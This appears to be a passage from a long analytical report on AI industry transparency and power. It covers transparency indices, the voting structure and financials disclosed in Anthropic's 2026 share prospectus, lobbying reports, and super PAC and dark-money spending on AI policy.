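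Google published a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 only after a long delay. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that British lawmakers took up the matter because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Customers start using a model on the day of its release, so a risk assessment published weeks later can't inform their decision. The 2025 indicator on risk testing therefore requires a company to publish its results when it releases the model. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned that point.

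OpenAI's documents became less detailed. For GPT-4, it described how automated systems and human reviewers caught people who broke its rules, and how it warned, suspended or banned them. It disclosed much less about enforcement in its document on o3. Even for GPT-4, OpenAI withheld other information, stating in its 2023 technical report that it would not disclose the model's size, hardware or training data.

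Companies have reasons for this secrecy. Authors and publishers are suing several developers over the use of copyrighted work, and a list of training data would help the plaintiffs. Google told the researchers that its training compute figures, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. Other companies said in 2024 that they did not have the information, or that getting lawyers, engineers and executives to approve its release took too much work.

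But these pressures apply to all the companies, and IBM scored 95. Wan and colleagues therefore attribute most of the variation to how much each company cares about transparency. IBM probably cares partly because of its customers. The top three companies in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products and so want to know what is in it. IBM advertises its models on this point. Fung, Graham and Weil similarly found that disclosure rules succeeded when buyers used the information in a decision they were already making. Customers don't fully explain the scores, since Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored 39.

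AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first among the six companies, although it too now withholds some information it used to disclose. In 2024 it reported the size of its training data and the compute, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it withheld all four figures.

### Did the index change what companies do?

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, hoped at its launch that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve. Companies had much to improve. To show what a good report would look like, the same group had to combine the practices of nine developers in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024).

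The 2024 edition provides the best evidence that the index had an effect. Fourteen companies published new facts in reports written for it, and AI21 Labs produced its first model card for Jurassic-2 in the process. The effect varied widely, though. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because it was inaccurate. Some companies told the researchers they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were, so the index may have given them a convenient way to meet existing demand.

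To separate the effect of public scrutiny from other causes, researchers have compared companies that were assessed before with companies that were not. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that face recognition systems from three companies worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that those three companies had narrowed the gap considerably, while two companies the first study had not covered still had large gaps. Bommasani and colleagues made a similar comparison of transparency scores in 2024. Companies they had scored the year before averaged about 58, and companies they were scoring for the first time averaged 57.5.

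So having been through the process once seems to have made little difference. The comparison is weak, because the newcomers had volunteered and could read the indicators before they wrote their reports. The index might have influenced both groups equally.

Its influence on the largest companies seems to have weakened since then. The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer. No one can compel companies to answer. The researchers can write a report on a company without its help, but they did so for only six, so Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, avoided a score by declining.

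Some of the effect has lasted. Eight of the 13 companies now say how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those statements. An earlier review of 16 companies that had promised the US government such protections found that 11 had published nothing about them. In all these cases the companies changed what they published, but none seems to have trained, tested or sold a model differently because of its score.

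### Scoring points without revealing much

A company can raise its score by meeting the easiest indicators first. In 2024, 12 of 14 companies described the risks of their models, which requires little more than listing them. Only five had published tests for unintended harms such as bias, and four had published tests for deliberate misuse.

A company can also earn points for information it doesn't have. Since 2025 the researchers have given a point to a company that says it lacks the information and names whoever holds it. The rule is reasonable, because a developer that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they used, but it makes some scores misleading. The company Writer earned every available point for data on the use of its model, including one for the amount of use, although no company published detailed figures on that. Writer had explained that it lacked such information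 from the businesses that run its models.

A company may also be able to raise its score through its choice of model. In 2024 each company nominated its own main model, and the researchers admitted that they could not tell whether it had picked the one that was easiest to be open about. Microsoft nominated Phi-2, a small model that anyone could already download. IBM's score of 95 in 2025 is for a model that cost about $10 million to build, and IBM risks much less by describing it than OpenAI or Google would by describing their most advanced systems.

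The researchers also don't verify the answers. They check whether a company has answered fully, but they can't inspect its servers. In 2024 Writer reported that it had used 1,024 chips for 74 days, or 910,000 chip-hours. But 1,024 chips running day and night for 74 days would come to about 1.8 million chip-hours. There may be an innocent explanation, such as chips standing idle half the time. Still, Bommasani and colleagues list the figures among the new information that contributed to Writer's score, without commenting on the difference, which an auditor would have asked about.

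A high score can still reflect real openness. IBM is the only company that gives outsiders such as auditors access to its training data, and the only one that describes the data well enough for others to recreate it. The researchers also publish every company's answers, so readers who doubt the scores can judge the answers themselves.

### How much of the index concerns power

Data, labour, compute and access to customers are sources of power over AI, and more than a third of the indicators in the 2025 index cover them. Companies score much worse on these indicators than on those about the rules they set for their models and users.

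| Subject | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data, including paid human work | 12 | 31% |
| Properties of the data | 5 | 15% |
| Compute | 9 | 26% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 5 | 25% |
| Products, customers and impact | 7 | 29% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 4 | 67% |
| Rules for users | 5 | 69% |
| Protection against misuse after release | 5 | 75% |

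Companies average about 27 per cent on the 38 indicators covering data, labour, compute and market reach, compared with about 71 per cent on the 14 covering behaviour, users and misuse. This looks like selective disclosure. Publishing its rules for users does a company little harm and may even protect it in court, but publishing details of its suppliers and customers could help competitors or people who want to sue it.

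Even among the 38, many indicators have little to do with power. Three of the nine on compute concern energy, carbon and water. Only three deal with human data work, down from seven in the first two editions, which had a separate indicator for wages. The most useful for tracking power are probably those on the company's data suppliers and what it pays them, its compute provider, the cost of the model, its five largest business customers and its five largest government contracts. Only IBM names the suppliers of its licensed data, and only IBM and Writer disclose what their models cost. No indicator covers shareholders, voting power, lobbying, political donations or the terms of exclusive deals.

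The companies with the most compute are also the least open about it. Of the nine points available for compute, Meta earned two, Amazon and Google one each, and OpenAI and Anthropic none. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models with the highest estimated training compute disclosed the least. Smaller companies could therefore raise the industry's average for years without telling the public anything more about the companies that matter most.

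### A scorecard that judges conduct

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, for which a panel of outside experts judges whether companies' safety practices are good enough. For the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies on six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. A company that publishes a poor safety plan can get a poor grade for it, whereas it would get a point on the transparency index for publishing the plan.

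Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, a D or D-. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that is far more capable than people. Seven of the eight also appear in the 2025 transparency index, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are again the top three of those seven. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the safety panel also relies heavily on what companies publish and can give little credit to a company that discloses little.

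The safety index addresses power slightly more directly because it covers a company's legal structure and mandate. But its grades depend on the panel's judgment of what adequate safety would require, and readers who don't share the institute's view of the dangers may reject those grades. A missing answer in the transparency index is harder to dispute, since anyone can check whether a company has said whose computers it used.

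## What Anthropic's share prospectus revealed about who controls the company

The transparency index depends on companies agreeing to answer, and it doesn't cover shareholders or voting power. US securities law requires companies to disclose both, but only when they want to sell shares to the public. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

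### What the law makes a company disclose

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and wait for the statement to take effect before selling shares to the general public. Most American companies use Form S-1 for their first public sale. The part of the form written for investors is the prospectus. A private company avoids these requirements by selling shares only to funds, wealthy individuals and its own staff.

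A company's prospectus must list the shares held by its directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. It must explain the rights each class of shares carries and report deals worth more than $120,000 with the company's directors, executives, large shareholders or their close relatives. It must also include audited accounts and the main risks of the investment.

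A false statement in a prospectus can cost a company far more than one in a blog post. Suppose Halden, the invented AI company, sells shares at $20 and leaves out an agreement that lets its cloud supplier veto new models. A newspaper finds the agreement, and the price falls to $14. Under Section 11 of the Act, people who bought in the offering can sue Halden for up to $6 a share without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Halden's directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Anyone who lies in a registration statement can go to prison for up to five years.

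SEC staff read the drafts and ask for changes, but they don't inspect the company. The auditor and the banks do most of the checking. The company pays both, though the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to be careful.

### What outsiders knew before the filing

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, set out what an outsider could establish on 7 October 2026. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which is public, gave a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect four of the seven directors. But the agreement that governs the trust was unpublished, and so was a voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed. loops could only presume that some large majority of shareholders had the power to dissolve the trust. In June, analysts at the data company PitchBook (2026) had described both founder control and the trust's future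 as "binary unknowns".

Other facts became public because listed companies had invested in Anthropic. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Amazon disclosed in a quarterly report that it had marked up its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in three months. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a Fortune report that roughly half of Amazon's and Google's recent profit gains from AI came from marking up their Anthropic stakes.

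Anthropic had already given the SEC a confidential draft in June. The law lets a company keep its drafts secret until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic eventually published all seven drafts, and a lawyer compared them in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). In the first draft, the trust elected most of the board and the founders had no special share. While the SEC was reviewing the documents in private, Anthropic added a share that gave the founders most of the votes. The public learned of the plan in September only because The Information and Reuters reported it.

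### Five classes of shares

The prospectus lists five classes of Anthropic common stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and the business news site NDTV Profit describe them in detail. "General votes" here means matters that ordinary shareholders decide.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
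| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

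Seven co-founders own Founder LLC: chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (president and board chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

If the members can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the 50.1 per cent. The Class F share has no expiry date and lapses only when fewer than three of the seven remain in the LLC for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity, but Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98 per cent and keep their say over the Class F share.

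The founders also vote their own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* took their holdings from the November version of the prospectus, which put each founder at about 3.2 per cent of Class A after the offering. Since Class A as a whole carries 49.9 per cent of general votes:

One founder's own shares: 3.2% × 49.9% ≈ 1.6% of votes

All seven founders' own shares: 7 × 1.6% ≈ 11.2%

With the Class F share: 50.1% + 11.2% ≈ 61.3%

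The seven founders would therefore control about 61 per cent of general votes if they all agreed. This figure is slightly too high because it includes options and other rights to shares they may not have received yet, which make up about 1 per cent of each founder's stake.

At the offering price of $83, the founders' shares were worth about $139 billion. Anthropic was worth between $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion, depending on whether you count shares it has promised but not yet issued, so the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. They control about 60 per cent of the general votes, while the shares that investors bought in the offering for $81.3 billion carry between 6 and 7 per cent.

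A 50.1 per cent share wins any ordinary vote, so the 61 per cent figure matters less than it seems. If three founders broke away and every other shareholder joined them, the remaining four would still win by about 56 per cent to 44.

### What the votes do not settle

Shareholders elect only three of the seven directors in general votes, and the trust elects the other four. The board appoints the chief executive, so the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but the directors it elected presumably could. A merger would normally need the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so either the trust's directors or the founders could block it. Executives, supervised by the board, decide whether to train a model, when to release it and what it may refuse to do. Shareholders don't vote on these decisions.

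The trust's majority can also be weaker in practice. In early October the trust had left one of its four board seats empty, so only three of the six directors were its choices. loops found that the certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break a tie.

According to Anthropic, the trustees choose their own successors. The four at the time of the filing were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was vacant. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If he is right, the founders' power extends well beyond the three board seats they fill, and the trust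 can check them only while they can't win the employees' support.

The balance of control will change as founders leave. Once the Class F share lapses, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report on KSL. Buyers of Class A shares would then have more say over the directors the trust doesn't choose, but replacing them all would take several years. Until the Class F share lapses, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

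### Revenue and run rates

The prospectus also let outsiders check years of press reports about Anthropic's revenue. Those reports mostly quoted run rates, which scale revenue from a short recent period up to a full year. For example, $1 billion earned in one month becomes a run rate of $12 billion.

In March 2026, AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) described Anthropic as generating $14 billion in annual revenue, but that was its run rate, not money it had already earned. Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion, about a third as much. The run rates themselves seem to have been roughly right. StorageNewsletter's *Anthropic Confidentially Submits Draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) reported one above $47 billion in June, and the prospectus shows second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, or $46.4 billion annualized.

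Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Auditors normally examine only the full-year accounts, so this figure has been checked less than the 2025 figure, though investors could sue if it were false.

The lawyer who compared the drafts thinks the SEC's staff made Anthropic more careful. Anthropic removed an early draft's claim of "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". It also added warnings that its run rate is not a forecast and includes income from customers it later cuts off for breaking its rules. The SEC's letters to the company were not yet public, so the lawyer inferred their contents from the edits.

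Even accurate financial accounts can mislead people who don't know how to read them. Anthropic reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the nine months, mostly because its value had risen. It had sold investors notes that convert into shares, so the amount it owed them rose with its value, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Its operating loss, which excludes the increase, was $1.26 billion.

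### Why the founders wanted control

Anthropic calls its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company says its mission is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and it fears that shareholders might demand quicker profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. It cites its decision not to build image and video generators as an example of restraint, and says this left more computing power for research and safety.

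Anthropic warns investors that its mission may lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares, and that Class A holders generally can't change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports further warnings that the founders' and trust's interests may differ from those of other shareholders. The founders' and trust's voting rights don't depend on how much of the company they own, and could make an unwelcome takeover harder. These warnings also protect Anthropic, because buyers will struggle to claim later that it misled them about control.

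Few investors seem to have minded. Anthropic priced the shares above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50. Unequal voting rights are common in the industry. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

Protecting founders from shareholders who want faster profits also protects them from those who want more caution. Reuters gives the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes. Activist shareholders spent years raising the issue of children's safety at its annual meetings while the company pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve child safety concerns.

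### Whether the structure can resist financial pressure

The law professor Maroussia Lévesque published *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) through the AI Now Institute on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. She compares Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary for-profit corporation; OpenAI, which began as a non-profit; and Anthropic, which has a trust. All three say they want to benefit humanity, but Lévesque finds that, despite their different structures, they all put money first when that aim conflicts with their finances. She attributes this to the enormous cost of training and running AI, which forces them to keep raising capital.

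Three companies are too few to prove that structure makes no difference, especially when all three need so much capital. Lévesque's conclusion also seems too sweeping. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, putting a $200 million contract at risk, and the government then barred its agencies from using the company's technology. The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up money on principle. It is weaker evidence that the structure matters, because the contract was small compared with the company's revenue and nothing suggests that the trust had to intervene.

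The best-known evidence for Lévesque's view comes from OpenAI. Its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within five days. The *Harvard Law Review* attributes his return to OpenAI's employees and to Microsoft, which was both an investor and the company's supplier of computing power. It raises the possibility that AI companies that reduce their shareholders' power have been solving the wrong problem.

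The Class F share protects Anthropic's founders from being outvoted, but it doesn't release the company from its financial commitments. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Nearly $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the offering, so it isn't about to run out of money. But if it delayed a profitable model for a year, it would still have to pay for the computers.

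Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would pace its training and releases and "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down at the frontier only if the rest of the industry did too. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant that Anthropic would delay a particular model until it is safe. Investors, at least, would be unwise to read his promise as a commitment to fall behind competitors.

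### SpaceX, OpenAI and the cloud partnerships

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public in June 2026. Power remained concentrated in Musk after the offering, whereas Anthropic's founders must at least persuade one another. Both companies had to tell buyers how they allocate votes, but neither had to justify the allocation to anyone else.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a registration statement, so outsiders still depend largely on what it chooses to announce. When it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it said that its non-profit foundation would appoint the board and own about 26 per cent of the company, and that Microsoft would own about 27 per cent. AI Central reports that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank invested a combined $110 billion in early 2026, which must have reduced those percentages unless the earlier holders bought more shares.

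The FTC can demand answers from a company before it sells shares, and even when it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law. It used this power for its January 2025 report on cloud partnerships. FTC staff described the contract terms and raised concerns that the partnerships could limit other developers' access to chips and engineers, make it costly for AI companies to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information.

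Voting power is an incomplete measure of control. Amazon and Google supply computing that Anthropic can't easily replace, and each holds Anthropic stock worth over $100 billion. Yet as Class N holders they have almost no votes, less voting power than a member of the public with one Class A share. The SEC requires the list of owners above 5 per cent to cover only voting shares, so a supplier could hold an enormous non-voting stake without appearing on it. Anthropic named Amazon and Google as Class N holders anyway.

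The FTC's report and a share prospectus complement each other. The FTC can ask about a contract term that might harm competitors, even if investors don't care about it. But its report was a single study that obscured confidential terms. A prospectus names the parties and often the sums, although companies may black out confidential terms they consider unimportant to investors.

### What a prospectus leaves out for citizens

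A company can't misstate material facts in a prospectus, and US courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. That test excludes much of what citizens might want to know about power. Anthropic mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but a risk section is meant to tell investors what could harm their investment. Anthropic doesn't have to disclose there who else would be harmed or whether they have any say. It also has no general duty to list every government agency that uses Claude, explain who decides what the model will refuse to do, or itemise its political spending. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes how the public learned from a leak that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal AI law.

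The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) warns that an AI downturn could hurt workers and retirement savers who own no AI stocks. The filing shows some of the connections that could spread such a downturn. In the same week as the offering, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately. All six make chips or sell computing, so money they invest in an AI developer may come back to them as sales.

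Now that its shares trade, Anthropic must publish quarterly and annual reports and promptly disclose certain major events. Reporters and legislative staff will be able to follow its revenue, supplier commitments and founders' holdings from year to year, which they could not do while it was private.

They will find it harder to hold the company accountable for what they learn. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its public purpose against profit. If the company is listed, those who sue must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, the minimum is about 24,000 shares. Someone who loses her job to Claude can't bring such a case, even though Anthropic's directors are supposed to consider her interests.

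## What lobbying and election filings show about the AI industry

Two federal laws require disclosure of some of a company's political spending, whether or not it sells shares to the public. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists to report each quarter what they spend to influence the federal government. The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 requires political committees to report who gave them money and whom they paid.

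### What a lobbying report contains

A company with its own lobbyists must send Congress a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report lists the lobbyists, the bills and other issues they worked on, the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted, and the company's lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000. Outside lobbying firms file a separate report for each client. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, checks a random sample of reports each year.

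Lobbyists don't have to state on the form which officials they met or what they wanted. If Halden lobbied against a bill requiring outside safety tests and a campaign group lobbied for it, both would enter the same bill number. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the filings don't show whether a company supported or opposed a listed issue, or whether its lobbying worked. People who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying also don't legally count as lobbyists, so a chief executive can make a case to the president without the report naming either of them.

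Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), the company contacted Congress and the White House about AI provisions in a children's online safety bill, export controls, President Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence", and a bill to make data-centre developers pay their own electricity costs. Readers cannot tell from this whether Anthropic wanted the electricity bill to pass.

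*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the combined lobbying spending of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the quarter. But Nvidia reported $2.15 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that the three companies' own figures add up to only $5.79 million.

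Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia uses the definition of lobbying in tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. The different definitions make the companies harder to compare, because the tax definition can also cover lobbying of state governments, but they can't explain why the same three reports produce two different sums. POGO may have added the fees that outside firms reported to the companies' own figures. That would count some money twice, because a company's own figure is supposed to include what it pays those firms. Annual figures for Nvidia also differ. Infobae gives $6 million for 2025, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $4.9 million.

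Spending is rising whichever sum is right. POGO found that the three companies spent 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. It puts their spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. Anthropic's own reports also show a steep rise. The company spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and ten times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

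Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, which is less than 0.02 per cent of its revenue for those months. The company could afford far more, so the amount is a poor measure of how much influence it could buy.

### What the lobbying totals include

News reports often quote totals for "AI lobbying" that measure different things. Fortune (2026) used a count by Issue One, a political reform group, while Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* added up lobbying firms' fees. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, described the consumer group Public Citizen's count of people.

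| Who counted | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| POGO | About $7.5 million, third quarter of 2026 | Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia on any subject |
| Issue One | $20 million, first quarter of 2026 | Federal lobbying by 11 technology companies on any subject, including $7.1 million by Meta |
| Bloomberg Government | Almost $130 million, 2025 | Lobbying firms' income from AI-related work for all clients |
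| Public Citizen | Over 3,500 people, 2025 | Federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues for any client |

The company totals include lobbying that has little to do with AI, such as Nvidia's lobbying on 6G networks and quantum computing. They also leave out the many other organisations that lobby on AI.

Public Citizen's count, which covers those other organisations, amounts to more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The number rose 170 per cent in three years, according to an AFP report in Politis, a Cypriot newspaper. But some of these lobbyists probably care little about how Congress regulates AI. For example, Truthout reports that the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls mentioned AI while lobbying about uncrewed vessels. The figure is therefore better evidence of how many industries now have an interest in AI than of how much power AI developers have.

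### Lobbying records in the European Union

The EU Transparency Register covers organisations that lobby the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission. Companies update their entries once a year and give their lobbying costs in bands, so the spending figures are less frequent and less precise than those in the American reports. The register is more useful for showing who met whom, because commissioners, senior officials and members of the European Parliament publish their meetings with lobbyists. The register's staff can remove an organisation that gives misleading information, which bars it from meeting commissioners, but they can't fine it.

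Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign for limits on corporate lobbying, used the register to estimate the technology industry's spending on lobbying. Politis reports their total as €151 million for 2025, up 55 per cent since 2021. The total relies on companies' own declarations. It also covers the whole technology industry, not only AI developers, so it doesn't show that AI developers lobby harder in Brussels than in Washington.

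### A donation through a super PAC

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must report its donors and its payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation of AI, started in August 2025. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a non-profit that wants stricter rules on political money, used FEC records to follow its funds:

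1. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave Leading the Future $12.5 million. His wife Anna gave the same amount.
2. Leading the Future passed $10 million to Think Big, a super PAC that supports Democrats, and another $10 million to American Mission, which supports Republicans.
3. Think Big spent about $6.7 million by the end of April 2026. It paid 96.8 per cent of this to Lantern Production Consultants, a company that someone had registered the previous October and whose address was a mail centre in Nevada.
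4. The network spent over $2.4 million on advertisements attacking Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was running for Congress and had co-written the state's AI safety law.

The records don't show that Brockman's own money paid for those advertisements. Leading the Future had raised about $125 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz personally gave $25 million each, their firm gave another $50 million, and the Brockmans gave nearly all the rest. Brockman's gift was a tenth of the total, so his proportional share of the $10 million that went to Think Big would be about $1 million.

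The payments are harder to follow once they reach Lantern. Campaign Legal Center alleges that Lantern and a similar company paid by American Mission are shells that conceal who made and placed the advertisements. In its view, federal law requires the super PACs to name those suppliers. The names matter because a super PAC that shares a supplier with a candidate may be coordinating with that candidate illegally.

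The complaint is only an allegation. By late October the network had paid over $30 million through such companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the news site The Intercept.

The FEC can act on the complaint but often moves slowly. Campaign Legal Center made a similar allegation against Donald Trump's 2020 campaign and, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022), waited more than 600 days before going to court. No more than three of the FEC's six members may belong to the same party, and finding a violation requires four votes. Super PACs therefore have little reason to expect a decision before the election they are trying to influence.

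### A donation through a non-profit

Dark money is election spending by groups that don't have to name their donors. In the United States these are mostly non-profits. When one gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names the non-profit but usually not the people who funded it.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has affiliated super PACs. No law required either organization to disclose the gift, and the public learned of it because Anthropic announced it. Many journalists assumed the money would pay for election campaigns. One example is Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

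Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its donation to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic revealed this only after the publication asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. When Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it stated that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026).

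The restriction still allows some political influence. Public First Action ran an advertisement that said New Jersey "needs leaders like" Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the advertisement didn't tell viewers how to vote, it didn't necessarily count as political activity under tax rules.

Anthropic's gifts may also let the group spend more of other donors' money on elections. Tax rules forbid a non-profit of this kind from making election campaigns its primary activity, and Transformer notes that lawyers have usually read this as limiting campaigns to half of its spending. If the group spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay within the limit.

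By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of this, and the group doesn't have to say who gave the rest.

The super PAC Leading the Future also has a non-profit, Build American AI. NOTUS reports that the super PAC gave it $5 million in 2025, a payment the super PAC had to disclose. But Build American AI doesn't have to name its direct donors. According to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), the non-profit announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would override state rules on AI.

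### How much each side spent

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimated in September that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups before the midterm elections. It describes the donations as an effort to elect candidates who would advance the donors' preferred policies. But it counts Anthropic among the donors, so the total appears to combine money from opposing camps, including some that the recipient may not spend on candidates.

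The two sides spent fairly similar amounts. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, the network around Public First Action, spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Public First's figure is self-reported and may include policy advertisements that FEC records leave out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against two congressional candidates, who both lost.

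Some election money supports AI regulation, although the head of a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The claim is also doubtful for lobbying, since Anthropic wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. Still, both networks promote AI and get much of their money from the technology industry, and voters who want far less AI have no comparable group.

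Totals by donor are larger because they include gifts that may be unrelated to AI policy. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the contributions of Andreessen and Horowitz at $116 million and those of the Brockmans at $50 million, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, according to NDTV Profit, nearly four times the two AI networks' combined spending. An index of power over AI that counted only AI super PACs would miss most of this money.

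### The contest over Alex Bores

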